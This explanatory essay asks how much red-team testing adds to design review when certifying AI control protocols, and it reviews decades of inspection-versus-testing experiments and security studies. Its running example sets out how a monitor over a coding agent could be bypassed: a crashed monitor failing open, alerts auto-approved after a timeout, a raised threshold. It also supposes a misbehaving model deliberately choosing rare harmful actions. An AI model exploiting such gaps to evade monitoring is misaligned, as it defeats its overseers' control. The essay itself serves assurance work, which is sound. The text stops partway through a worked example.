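# How much assurance red-team testing adds over design review for AI control protocols

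## What is being certified, and what do the two kinds of checking do?

An AI control protocol is a set of monitoring, permission and containment measures meant to limit harm even if the AI model it governs misbehaves. People then rely on the protocol instead of having to trust the model, so someone must judge whether the protocol is good enough. That certifier may be the developer's safety staff, a customer, a regulator, or one of the outside auditors that leading AI companies promised the White House in 2026 they would hire.

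A certifier can check a control protocol in two ways. Design review means judging the protocol by reading its specification and the argument for it, without running it. Red-team testing means running the protocol while a team tries to make it fail. Review can begin before anyone has written code, so it tends to come first, and the certifier then has to decide whether to pay for a red team as well.

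In one simple scheme, a software company lets an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs code on its own, work inside an isolated environment, meaning a group of machines with no route to the internet or to customer data. A separate program, the monitor, reads each action the agent proposes and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below 70 go ahead. A score of 70 or higher stops the action and sends an alert to a person on duty, who reads it and allows or refuses the action.

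The company's engineers write down why they think the coding scheme is safe enough. They argue that the agent can do damage only through actions the monitor scores, that the monitor gives most harmful actions a high score, and that the person refuses the harmful ones. With evidence attached, that document becomes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls for explicit assumptions in its *assurance case* entry, which defines the broader term. The coding scheme relies on several assumptions, including that the person on duty has time to read the actions under review.

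### Three places where a defect can sit

A defect is a flaw in a design, its implementation or its configuration that can lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system does something it should not. The distinction comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, who call a defect a "fault". They add that a defect can lie dormant until some input activates it, so a badly flawed system can run for a long time without failing.

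The coding scheme could have a flaw in its design. Suppose the specification lets an action go ahead if the person on duty has not answered within ten minutes. The engineers expected few alerts, but on a busy day there are hundreds, and harmful actions go ahead unread even though every component works as specified. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault and list "unwarranted assumptions" among its forms. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, because the system complied with its specification.

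A sound design can also be implemented incorrectly. Suppose the specification requires every action to wait when the monitor gives no score, but a programmer writes error handling that returns zero when the monitor crashes. Zero is below the threshold of 70, so the action goes ahead. Engineers call this failing open. It is common enough that OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by a security foundation, has a new category that includes it.

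The last place a fault can enter is configuration. The design and the code may both be right, but an administrator raised the threshold from 70 to 90 during a noisy week and never put it back. Maintenance on a live system often introduces such errors, so the scheme a reviewer approved in March may not be the one running in June. Misconfiguration rose from fifth place in OWASP's 2021 ranking to second in 2025, and 3 per cent of the applications that contributors tested had at least one weakness of this type. OWASP attributes the rise to engineers leaving more of an application's behaviour to its settings.

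Insecure design is sixth in the same ranking, but this is weak evidence that design defects are the rarer problem. The underlying data mostly cover what the industry can test for automatically, and nobody has an automatic test for design defects such as a wrong assumption about how busy a person will be.

AI companies have encountered both implementation and configuration defects in their own test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an example of each. A previously unknown software flaw broke the isolation of an OpenAI environment, and Anthropic's supposedly offline tests had a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about.

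### Reading and running

A design reviewer reads the specification, diagrams and safety argument, and checks whether the argument is coherent and its assumptions are believable. The reviewer can then conclude that, if the parts behave as described and the assumptions are true, the scheme limits harm as claimed. A good reviewer could find the problem with the ten-minute rule by multiplying the expected alerts per hour by the minutes each one takes. The reviewer could not find the crashed monitor or the threshold of 90, because neither is in the documents.

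Reading can cover more than the design. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), NIST's guide for security assessors, uses "examination" for all checking by reading, including the reading of system configurations, firewall rules and logs. An examiner who opens the settings file finds the 90 in a minute. The guide rates testing as less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses of policy and configuration, because testers are short of time and avoid anything that might disrupt the system. It gives no figures for this judgement, which is hard to reconcile with its remark a few paragraphs earlier that testing lets an organisation measure its compliance in configuration management. Still, a certifier could get part of what a red team adds to design review by reading more.

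The red team tests the scheme as deployed, with its real code, its real settings and a real person on duty. In the coding example, the team takes the agent's place and starts inside the environment. The closest equivalent in ordinary security is what Scarfone and colleagues call internal testing, in which assessors assume the identity of a trusted insider. If the team gets a harmful action through, this shows, without further assumptions, that the attack worked against that version on that day. Someone still has to work out whether the cause lies in the design, the code or the settings.

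If nothing gets through, the team can conclude only that these testers failed in the hours they had. Real attackers can take as long as they like. Scarfone and colleagues warn in particular about covert tests, which the organisation's technical staff do not know about. Covert testers normally use the simplest weakness that gets them in and often stop at an agreed level of access, so they can succeed and still leave most of the defects unlisted.

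Anyone who tests a system by running it also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. For software flaws, the oracle is generally the specification. A tester using that oracle would see an action go ahead unread after ten minutes and record a pass, because the specification allows it. A red team's oracle is whether harm got through, so it may catch design defects that ordinary testing would pass.

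Software engineers have several more methods, which can also be divided into reading a system and running it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish static verification, done without executing the system, from dynamic verification, which exercises it. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014) make the same distinction in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*.

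| Method | Reads or runs | What the checker works from | In the coding scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Reads | The specification and the argument for it | Ask what happens when nobody answers an alert |
| Inspection | Reads | A document or code, with a structured procedure | Go through the monitor's error handling line by line |
| Functional testing | Runs | The specification | Submit actions that ought to score above 70 and see whether they stop |
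| Structural testing | Runs | The layout of the code | Choose inputs until every branch has run, including the one for a crash |
| Penetration testing | Runs | An intruder's aims | Try to reach the internet from inside the environment |
| Red-team testing | Runs | Whatever would make the whole scheme fail | Try to get a harmful action past the monitor, the person and the isolation together |
| Mutation analysis | Runs, on altered copies | Small artificial defects | Change "below 70" to "below 90" in the code and see whether any test fails |

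Inspection is the software counterpart of design review, and much of the evidence on how well reading finds defects comes from it. Unlike the other entries, mutation analysis measures the tests rather than the system. The analyst plants small defects and counts how many the tests detect.

Inspecting a program can be much like testing it. In two of the experiments that Runeson and colleagues analyse, inspectors and testers had the same usage scenarios for the same small C programs. People in both groups wrote down inputs and the outputs they expected, but only the testers then ran the programs.

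### Finding defects and justifying confidence

Suppose the coding scheme contains twenty defects. Review finds twelve of them in thirty hours, and a red team working separately finds six in sixty hours. Effectiveness is the share of existing defects that a method finds, so it is 60 per cent for the review and 30 per cent for the red team. Efficiency is the number of defects found per hour of work, which is 0.4 for the review and 0.1 for the red team. Miss probability is the chance that one application of a method fails to find a particular defect. A careful reviewer's miss probability may be low for the ten-minute rule, but for the threshold of 90 it is 1 if the reviewer never opens the settings file, even if the average across all defects is good.

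All of this assumes that somebody knows the total number of defects, and outside an experiment nobody does. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, doubt that a program even has a definite number of defects. In practice people identify a defect by the change that made the failure go away, and another team would have made different changes and reached a different count. An effectiveness of 60 per cent therefore means 60 per cent of the defects that an experimenter listed.

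Counting defects also treats them as equally serious, so a red team that finds more defects than another can still reduce the risk by less. Suppose a version of the scheme has eleven defects. Ten are minor, and each lets a harmful action through once in a million actions. The eleventh does so once in a thousand. If no two defects let through the same action, the chance that a given action leads to a failure is about 0.00101. Red team A finds all ten minor defects, and once the company repairs them the chance falls to 0.001, an improvement of about 1 per cent. If red team B instead finds only the eleventh, repairing it lowers the chance to 0.00001, about a hundredth of what it was.

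Frankl and colleagues worked out the general version of this with simple probability models. They compared debug testing, which looks for defects, with operational testing, which runs a program on the mix of inputs expected in normal use and waits for failures. They judged each by how reliable the program was after repairs. Neither is always better, and in some cases the technique that finds the most failures leaves the less reliable program because the failures it finds are trivial.

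Their weights do not transfer directly to a scheme that contains an adversary. A one-in-a-million action is rare only if actions occur by chance, and a misbehaving model might choose it on purpose. Team A's ten small repairs could then be worth much more than calculated.

A further problem for Team B is that the certifier cannot see the 0.00001. The certifier sees only a report of one defect, which might mean that the scheme was nearly clean or that the team was weak, and cannot tell which from the count. Team A's longer report is just as ambiguous, since finding ten defects may mean that few are left, or that the engineering was careless and many remain. Frankl and colleagues say that defect hunting does not yield "a technically defensible assessment of the reliability that results". Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, make the same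 complaint about testers generally. They say that no testing short of trying every input can prove a program free of faults, and that the way people infer future reliability from a finite set of results is "often arbitrary".

The certifier wants assurance, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard in final draft, defines as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Here, the claim is that a system has a stated property. It must be true or false, and it can include limits on the property, uncertainty, duration and conditions. "During the next six months, with this model and these settings, the chance that the agent completes a harmful action is below one in a thousand" would qualify, but "The coding scheme is safe" would not. Test and inspection results both count as evidence for such a claim.

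One definition of assurance in NIST's glossary includes "sufficient resistance to intentional penetration or by-pass" as well as correct function and protection against accidental error. By that definition, a certifier of a control protocol has to consider deliberate attempts to defeat it, whether through design review or red-team testing.

### The question, and where to look for an answer

Call the claim C. After the reviewers pass the scheme, the certifier assigns C a probability, P(C | review). After the red team reports, that probability becomes P(C | review, red-team result). The question is how far apart the two probabilities should be.

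How much red-team testing adds depends largely on which defects the team is good at finding. A team that reliably catches only the flaws reviewers have already caught adds almost nothing, so the relevant miss probability is the team's chance of missing a defect that survived review. Testing can also lower confidence as well as raise it. A successful attack should lower confidence in the scheme as it stands, and confidence in the repaired scheme has to be assessed separately because, as Avižienis and colleagues note, removing one defect can introduce another. They also judged, in 2004, that there was no widely accepted basis in probability theory for security against intentional attack, so a certifier who writes down a value for P(C) is partly recording a judgement.

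Most of the relevant evidence comes from ordinary software and computer security. A control protocol also consists largely of code and settings, with some people involved, but it is uncertain how far the findings carry over to the oversight of capable models. Software researchers have compared reading and testing directly by having people do each on the same programs. Runeson and colleagues trace these experiments back to the early 1970s, and *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2016) describes decades of intensive work on the effectiveness and efficiency of both methods. Computer security adds evidence from outside the laboratory, where systems are in real use and face motivated attackers.

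Runeson and colleagues cite a count of 133 repeat studies across software engineering. The results held up fully in 82 per cent of cases when the original researchers repeated their own work and in 26 per cent when outsiders did, so no single experiment comparing inspection with testing deserves much weight. *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies and found the results often inconclusive. It recommended inspection for requirements and design, and testing for code, and suggested that the methods might complement each other because they find different types of defect.

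## Which finds more defects, inspection or testing?

Experimenters who compare the two directly use small programs with known defects and count how many readers and testers each find. Testers found more in some experiments, readers found more in others, and in several they found about as many as each other. Later experimenters often reused the earlier programs and tried to explain the earlier results, so the experiments are easier to follow in chronological order.

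### Two early experiments

Testing did better in an experiment that Hetzel, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, completed in 1976. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) reports that he recruited 39 graduate students and professionals and paid them $75 to $200, depending on their results. Each person used one reading method and two testing methods, each on a different program, and the programs had 64, 164 and 170 statements. For the reading method, they worked out what each small block of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the official specification. For one testing method, they chose inputs from the specification alone, and for the other they also tried to execute every statement.

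The two testing methods gave similar results, but the readers found significantly fewer defects. Results differed more between programs than between methods. Hetzel also found that people reported only about half of the failures their own test runs revealed.

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, found inspection as effective as testing. The participants were 59 experienced professionals taking a course for IBM employees. They all worked on the same 63-statement program, which arranged text into lines and contained 15 defects. Sixteen people tested it from the specification alone, and another sixteen also had the source code. The remaining 27 inspected the code in nine teams of three, whose members prepared separately and then met for up to 90 minutes. Lott and Rombach report that participants found only about a third of the defects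 on average.

Inspection did poorly here, because it only matched testing in effectiveness while using three people per result instead of one. It also took the most time per defect. The inspectors did no better despite having an advantage, since Myers assigned people by experience instead of at random, and the inspection teams had the most practice with both the programming language and inspections. Pairs who tested separately and then pooled their findings had the best results, both in defects found and in time per defect.

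### Basili and Selby's experiment

The best evidence for reading comes from *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), which reports an experiment run three times with 74 people in total. The first two groups were students at the University of Maryland, 29 in 1982 and 13 in 1983. The third, in 1984, consisted of 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who wrote ground support software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average.

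The experiment used four programs, between about 145 and 365 lines long, and each group worked on three of them. Two came from the earlier experiments: Myers's text formatter and a program from Hetzel's study that maintains a database of references. The others were a plotting routine and a small library for handling lists. The four programs contained 34 defects in total. At least 19 were mistakes the original programmers had made during development, and the experimenters planted some of the rest.

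Every participant used three methods, each on a different program. Code readers worked upwards from small blocks to a description of the whole program, then compared that description with the specification. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code. They divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and chose test cases from each group, especially at its edges. Structural testers had the code and tried to execute every statement. They saw the specification only after they finished running the program, and used it to judge the output. Because everyone used every method, a few unusually good programmers could not make one method look better than it was. Everyone in a group also worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could pass on hints.

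Among the professionals, readers found 16.0 percentage points more of the defects than the average for the two testing methods (95 per cent confidence interval 9.9 to 22.1). Functional testers found 11.2 points more than structural testers, so readers were about 10 points ahead of functional testers and about 22 ahead of structural testers. Readers were also faster, finding 3.3 defects an hour against 1.8 for each kind of testing.

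This result is more impressive because the experiment put reading at a disadvantage. The professionals mainly used functional testing at work and had only a four-hour tutorial on all three methods, so practice cannot explain why they read so well. The programs also had no explanatory comments, which Basili and Selby call a worst case for readers. The professionals wrongly thought functional testing was the most effective method.

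The students' results were different. In the 1982 group, readers and functional testers did about equally well, and both found about 13 percentage points more of the defects than structural testers. In the small 1983 group, the methods did not differ significantly. Averaged over all 74 people, readers found 54 per cent of the defects, functional testers 55 per cent and structural testers 41 per cent. The evidence that reading finds more defects than functional testing therefore comes only from the 32 professionals. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, reports the same advantage for reading, but it probably describes the same experiment, since it compares the same three methods in the same kind of satellite work.

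It is unclear why the professionals read better. Their years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of defects they found. It is also unclear why Hetzel's readers did so much worse. Basili and Selby point out that their reading technique differed from his, but as Lott and Rombach describe it, Hetzel's was very similar. His readers also started from the smallest blocks and built up a description to compare with the specification.

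The choice of program mattered more than the choice of method, as Hetzel had also found. On average the professionals found 5.2 of the 7 defects in the list library (75 per cent), 4.2 of the 9 in the text formatter and 3.4 of the 12 in the database program (28 per cent). A certifier who hears that a team "usually finds about half" of the defects should therefore ask what kind of system the team was examining.

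### What testers overlooked, and what they believed

A tester can miss a defect by not choosing an input that triggers it, or by triggering it and not noticing. Basili and Selby could tell these cases apart because their software recorded every input without the testers' knowledge. The 61 testers whose runs they analysed chose inputs that made 68.0 per cent of the defects visible in the program's output, but noticed only 70.3 per cent of those. Multiplying these figures suggests that they found about 48 per cent of all the defects, and would have found about 68 per cent if they had noticed every defect visible in their output.

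Testers in this experiment compared output with a specification and missed three in ten visible failures. Hetzel's participants missed about half, and Myers also complained that his professionals overlooked many. A red team trying to reach the internet will probably notice when it succeeds. But if success means that one harmful action went ahead among thousands of harmless ones in a log, the red team may overlook it, much as these testers overlooked failures.

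The share of the program's statements that testers executed did not correlate with the share of defects they found, either. However, average coverage was 97.0 per cent and most testers were close to 100 per cent, so coverage varied little and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

After each session, the professionals also estimated what share of the defects they had found. On average, they estimated 75 per cent but had found 50. The correlation between estimates and actual results was 0.79 for readers and 0.57 for structural testers, and there was none for functional testers. Readers who thought they had done well had therefore generally done better than readers who thought they had done badly. They could still have been overconfident, because a reader who always guessed 25 points too high would have a perfect correlation.

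This is probably because readers know which parts of the code they didn't understand, while functional testers see only the outputs of the tests they run. A red team that attacks a control protocol without access to its code or settings is in a similar position to the functional testers. If such a team claims to have found most of the defects, this experiment gives a certifier little reason to believe it.

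### Different defects

Basili and Selby also sorted the 34 defects by type. The table gives the average share of each type that people found, across all three groups.

| Type of defect | Number | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a wrong assumption about something outside the module | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation: a wrongly calculated value | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
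| Control: the program takes the wrong path | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data: wrong use of a data structure | 3 | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Initialisation: a wrong starting value | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Cosmetic: a spelling mistake in a message | 1 | 17% | 8% | 8% |

Readers found significantly more interface defects than either group of testers, and functional testers found significantly more control defects than the other two groups. The failing-open defect in the coding scheme is an interface defect, because the part that decides whether to stop an action treats the crashed monitor's zero as a real score.

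Reading's advantage on interface defects may be smaller than it appears. Six of the thirteen were in the list library, and most of those seem to come from one misunderstanding about where a list ends. For example, one routine treats a single-element list as empty, and another returns a length that is one too small. A reader who spots the misunderstanding once can find it in every routine, while a tester needs a separate lucky input for each. This is a real strength of reading, but finding these six defects is closer to one success than to six.

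### Adding the time to find the cause

Basili and Selby argued that counting defects per hour understates the value of reading, because a reader who finds a discrepancy is already looking at the code responsible, while a tester has seen only a symptom and still has to find the cause. In 1995 Kamsties and Lott checked this at the University of Kaiserslautern by adding a final step in which everyone had to locate the cause of each failure. They ran the experiment twice, with 27 and then 23 students, on three C programs of 260 to 282 lines. In the second run the programs had 11, 14 and 11 defects. Lott and Rombach later described the experiment.

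In the second run, reported by Lott and Rombach, the three methods did not differ significantly in the share of failures that people observed. Readers and functional testers then located the causes of about the same share of defects, and structural testers located fewer. Readers needed very little extra time to locate the causes, as Basili and Selby had expected, but they had taken so long to find the discrepancies that functional testers were still the most efficient overall. People again found about half of the defects. Measures of their experience did not correlate significantly with their results.

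### An experiment that reversed when others repeated it

In *Detection or isolation of defects?* (2003), Runeson and Andrews compared inspection with structural testing among 30 students at Washington State University. The inspectors followed scenarios of how someone would use the program, while the testers tried to execute every branch. The testers detected significantly more defects, but the inspectors traced a larger share of their detected defects to a cause, about 90 per cent compared with 80 per cent for the testers. The two groups also tended to find different defects, which Runeson and Andrews took as a reason to combine the methods.

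Runeson and Andrews repeated the experiment at the same university two years later, with the same programs and instructions. In 2008 a group at Åbo Akademi University in Finland ran a version with different programs. Runeson and colleagues published all three experiments together in 2014. Each program had nine defects, and the table gives averages per person.

| | First experiment, 2003 | Repetition, 2005 | Finnish version, 2008 |
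|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 30 students | 14 students | 22 student interns |
| Defects detected by inspection | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Defects detected by testing | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Minutes spent on inspection | 105 | 93 | 115 |
| Minutes spent on testing | 115 | 152 | 117 |

Testing's advantage disappeared when the study was repeated. Testers spent an hour longer than inspectors but found no more defects, so inspection was significantly faster per defect. In a Finnish study, inspectors found three times as many defects as testers, and half of the testers found none.

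Runeson and colleagues think time was probably a large part of the explanation. The American students could start when they liked within a window, and nobody checked that they stopped after two hours, while the Finnish group enforced the limit. But time alone cannot explain the Finnish result, because the testers in 2003 worked for almost exactly as long as the Finnish testers and found four times as many defects.

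The Finnish and American experiments also differed in many other ways. The Finnish programs came from embedded systems, one for spacecraft data collection and one for smart cards, and the researchers had planted the defects by hand. The American programs contained defects that a programmer had made unintentionally. The Finnish inspectors worked informally from detailed requirements instead of following usage scenarios, and the testers tried to cover the requirements instead of the branches of the code. Runeson and colleagues cannot say which difference was responsible. They calculate that separating just four possible causes would take sixteen experiments.

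When the three experiments were analysed together, the choice between inspection and testing accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in the number of defects people detected, and the experiment they took part in accounted for about 13 per cent. The interaction between the two accounted for a further 11 per cent, which means that the effect of the method depended on the experiment. The method therefore matters, but nobody could have predicted from the first experiment which method would do better in the third.

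Later repetitions of the comparison between code reading and the two kinds of testing have not settled which method finds more defects. Runeson and colleagues mention a series of repetitions at four sites, where time limits, training and session lengths varied. Both kinds of testing did better than code reading in that series, the opposite of what Basili and Selby had found among professionals. The code readers' results also varied a good deal from one program to another.

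Runeson and Andrews could not reproduce their own result, even with the same materials at the same university. Certifiers therefore have reason to be wary of any claim that one method finds a fixed percentage more defects than the other, including the 16-point difference reported by Basili and Selby.

### Why the published averages favour testing

Taken without the individual experiments, the averages clearly favour testing. Stefan Wagner's 2006 survey, *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, reports a mean effectiveness of 49.85 per cent for testing and 34.14 per cent for inspection. Basili and Selby found almost the same gap among professionals, but in favour of inspection.

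The ranges behind the two means overlap almost completely. Wagner's figures run from 7.2 to 89 per cent for testing and from 8.5 to 92.7 per cent for inspection. He collected them from a review of 68 papers. He gave every value the same weight, whether it came from a single experiment or was already an average of many, because he often could not find out how many people or projects a figure represented. He wanted to supply rough values for a model of quality assurance costs, and he says the survey was not meant for testing hypotheses about particular techniques.

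The averages also compare different things. Basili and Selby had the same people look for the same defects in the same programs. Wagner's inspection figures cover all kinds of documents, including requirements and designs, and his testing figures cover everything from single components to whole systems. If people tend to inspect material in which defects are harder to find, inspection can have a lower average even if it is the better method for every kind of material.

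A survey that averages separate studies of each method can rank the worse method first. Suppose that reading finds 80 per cent of the defects in easy material and 30 per cent in hard material, while testing finds 70 and 20 per cent. Suppose also that there are five published studies of each method. If four of the testing studies and one of the reading studies used easy material, and the rest used hard material, testing averages 60 per cent and reading averages 40 per cent. The survey would put testing 20 points ahead, although reading is 10 points better on both kinds of material. Nobody has shown that this happened in Wagner's data, but his method would not prevent it.

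Wagner's efficiency figures are another reason not to rely on averages. Inspection has the higher mean (1.87 defects per hour of work, against 1.26 for testing) but the lower median (1.18 against 1.5). A few very productive inspections, at up to 6 defects an hour, raise its mean above testing's.

The direct experiments hold the code constant, so they give a certifier better evidence about which method to choose for a given piece of code. Wagner's ranges are better evidence of how much results vary in practice. By his figures, a review or a test campaign may find less than a tenth of the defects or almost nine-tenths.

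### From small programs to a control protocol

The programs in these experiments were tiny. The largest had 365 lines, which one person can read in an afternoon and more or less keep in mind. A control protocol's monitor, permission system and isolated environment could easily run to many thousands of lines. Wagner gives an average of 13.2 hours of work to inspect a thousand lines of code. At that rate, inspecting 100,000 lines would take about 1,300 hours, or most of a year for one person. Testers can try to break a system without reading every line, though a larger system also has more places they could miss.

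Small programs also lack some of the defects that testing is good at finding. None of these experiments involved a network, a settings file that someone had changed, or a tired person approving alerts, so defects that exist only in the deployed system, such as the coding scheme's raised threshold, could not appear. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a red team can find that a reader of the documents cannot.

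Many of the participants were students, and none of the testers was a professional attacker. Skill probably matters a lot. Wagner quotes a rule of thumb from Jones, a writer on software costs, that ordinary unit testing by programmers seldom finds more than 25 per cent of defects, while a series of well-planned tests by a professional group can together find more than 80 per cent. But skilled reviewers should also find more defects than student readers, and in the one experiment here that compared students with professionals using the same methods, reading had a larger lead over testing among the professionals. All of the readers and testers were people, so the results don't show how well AI systems would do either job.

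The experimenters also removed false alarms before counting defects. In the three experiments of Runeson and colleagues, people reported roughly as many false alarms as real defects. Most of the false alarms were vague guesses, since people had nothing to lose by guessing. If a reviewer gives a certifier twenty concerns and ten are groundless, someone has to find out which ten. A red team that got a harmful action past the protocol can show that action, which makes its report easier to check.

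Data on repair effort support the advice in *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?* to use inspection for requirements and design. In Wagner's survey, removing a defect took about 1 hour of work after a requirements review, 2.3 hours after a design review and 8.4 hours after a system test. A defect found only once the software was in use took an average of 27 hours to remove, even after Wagner excluded two extreme values.

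The experiments, however, are weaker evidence about design review than about code, because nobody in them read a design. Basili and Selby left out defects in requirements and specifications, so their readers could treat the specification as correct and look for places where the code departed from it. Design reviewers can't do that, because the specification is what they are reviewing. To find the problem with the ten-minute rule in the coding scheme, they have to know, or guess, how many alerts a person can read on a busy day.

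## How much does a second method find after the first?

If a review and a red team each find half of the defects, together they might find all of them, or only half if both find the same ones. A certifier therefore can't work out how much the second method would add from the totals for each.

Researchers have mostly compared methods with each other rather than measured how much a second finds after the first. In *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (Scandariato, Walden and Joosen, 2013), nine participants examined two blogging applications and found more vulnerabilities in less time by scanning the source code with tools than by attacking from outside. That result helps a company decide which method to use first, but not whether the other is worth paying for afterwards. *The combination of inspection and testing technologies* (2002), a report from the Fraunhofer research organisation,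 notes that very little published work covers using inspection and testing together, although there is plenty on each alone.

### Overlap in security studies

Some security researchers have searched the same application with several methods and compared the vulnerabilities, or defects that an attacker can exploit, that each method found. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner searched nine versions of a small community website, each written by a different professional team in 30 hours for a programming contest.

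Finifter read the source code of all nine versions in about 26 hours and confirmed each vulnerability he suspected by writing an attack that exploited it. The researchers also ran an automated attack tool against the running versions, without giving it the code.

The two methods together found 91 vulnerabilities. Review found 71, the tool found 39, and 19 were on both lists. Adding the tool after the review therefore raised the total by 20, or 28 per cent.

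Even the overlap of 19 is misleadingly high, because 18 of those shared findings came from a single version, written in Perl. That version had no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in another user's browser, so it had many vulnerabilities that either method could find easily. In the other eight versions, review found 41 vulnerabilities and the tool found 18, with only one in common.

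By my count of their data the difference is partly built into the methods.

Sixteen of the vulnerabilities that only the review found, such as unsafe storage of passwords, affected a whole application. An attacker who sees only web pages has little chance of learning how the server stores passwords.

Finifter and Wagner also looked at why the review had missed the other 20. In eight cases, Finifter had found a similar vulnerability elsewhere in the same version, so he knew what to look for but overlooked it. Another eight were in framework code, the ready-made components the teams had built on, which he had not set out to read. For the last four, he had found nothing similar in that version and may not have known enough to recognise them. A more careful review with a wider scope might have found 16 of the 20 without any attack.

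The 28 per cent is a poor estimate of what a red team would add to a design review. Finifter reviewed code rather than a design, and the attacks came from a commercial tool that could not plan, so a skilled team would probably have found more.

Larger systems show even less overlap. In studies published in 2011 and 2013, Austin and colleagues compared four techniques on medical records systems of about 280,000 to 490,000 lines. One was static scanning, in which a tool searches the source code for suspicious patterns. The other three were attacks on the running system, made by an automated tool, by people following test cases written in advance, and by people improvising from experience. Scanning found the most vulnerabilities, although at best 26 per cent of its alerts were real. Each technique found some vulnerabilities that the others missed.

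Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two scanning tools and two automated attack tools, and students did much of the manual work.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanning | 823 | 822 |
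| Improvised manual attack | 185 | 157 |
| Scripted manual attack | 37 | 11 |
| Automated attack | 23 | 13 |

The four techniques found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, and 1,003 of them (97 per cent) were found by only one technique. The only vulnerability that scanning had in common with the three kinds of attack was error pages that revealed sensitive information about the system.

Part of this gap comes from how people count vulnerabilities. The scanners reported 233 places in the code that did too little to restrict requests forged by another website. An attack tool made a single report that the application had no protection against such requests. If these are all one defect, the scanners found 591 vulnerabilities instead of 823, and one more vulnerability appears on both lists.

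The two scanners also found mostly different vulnerabilities. One found 598 and the other 235, with only about ten in common. The second scanner therefore added about 225 to the first scanner's results, slightly more than the 210 that all three kinds of attack added to the results of both scanners. Two tools that both read code can thus differ in what they find as much as tools that read code and attacks that run it. A certifier shouldn't assume that a red team will find different defects merely because it runs the system.

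### When the second method adds little

Laitenberger got a less encouraging result when he studied code inspection combined with structural testing. Runeson and colleagues report that he found limited gains from combining the two.

This is plausible for inspection and structural testing, because structural testers work from the same code that the inspectors have just read. The testers may also have been weak. *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006), the technical-report version of Wagner's survey, describes an experiment on inspection and testing in which teams of structural testers found an average of 17 per cent of the defects. This is probably Laitenberger's experiment. In Basili and Selby's data, too, structural testers were never more than about six points ahead of code readers on any type of defect. A red team that attacks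 a live control protocol has more to work with, because it also encounters the settings and the person on duty.

Testing after inspection also found little in a case study by Elberzhager, Rosbach and colleagues (2012), reported in *Inspection and Test Process Integration based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies*. Unlike the security researchers, they fixed the defects found by the first method before starting the second, as a company would. Six people inspected about 7,300 lines of a 57,000-line program for 24 hours and found 189 defects that needed correction. Two testers then found seven more functional defects and six usability problems in about 14 hours, including the time to locate and correct them.

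Inspection found 189 defects and testing then found 13. At least some of the 189 were unclear or missing comments, which no test could reveal and which do no harm while the program runs. The testers ran only about 40 prepared cases each, mostly walking through the main functions, and dropped their plan to test individual components because the code was too hard to test that way. The 13 findings may therefore mean that few defects were left or that the testing was light, and the case study doesn't show which.

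Most of the seven functional defects appeared when the testers used two parts of the program together. A person who inspects one part at a time can easily miss such defects, even after many hours of reading.

### A model of easy and hard defects

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when a second method adds a lot and when it adds little. In their model, each defect has its own probability of being missed by each method. For defect i, let a(i) be the probability that a review misses it and b(i) the probability that a red team misses it.

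Suppose that, for any particular defect, the result of the review does not change the red team's chance of finding it. Both then miss defect i with probability a(i) × b(i). Averaging over all the defects the system might contain, and giving likelier defects more weight, produces:

average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the red team tends to miss the same defects as the reviewers, and negative if it tends to find the ones they miss. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of defects and the red team misses 50 per cent, the share that survives both is 30 per cent only if the covariance is zero. More defects survive if it is positive and fewer if it is negative, so a certifier who knows only the two miss rates could be wrong to multiply them.

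For a second review by different people, b is the same as a, and the formula becomes:

average of a² = (average of a)² + variance of a

A second review can't catch more defects than multiplying the two reviews' miss rates would suggest, because the variance in how hard defects are to find is never negative. It catches fewer unless every defect is equally hard for reviewers to find, which Littlewood and colleagues think never happens in practice. A defect that has survived one review is probably a hard one, so the next reviewers will probably miss it too.

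Suppose, for example, that the coding scheme is expected to contain ten defects, five in the design and five in the configuration. Reviewers miss a design defect with probability 0.3. They rarely open the settings files, so they miss a configuration defect with probability 0.9. After the review, 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 design defects and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 configuration defects remain on average, 6.0 in all.

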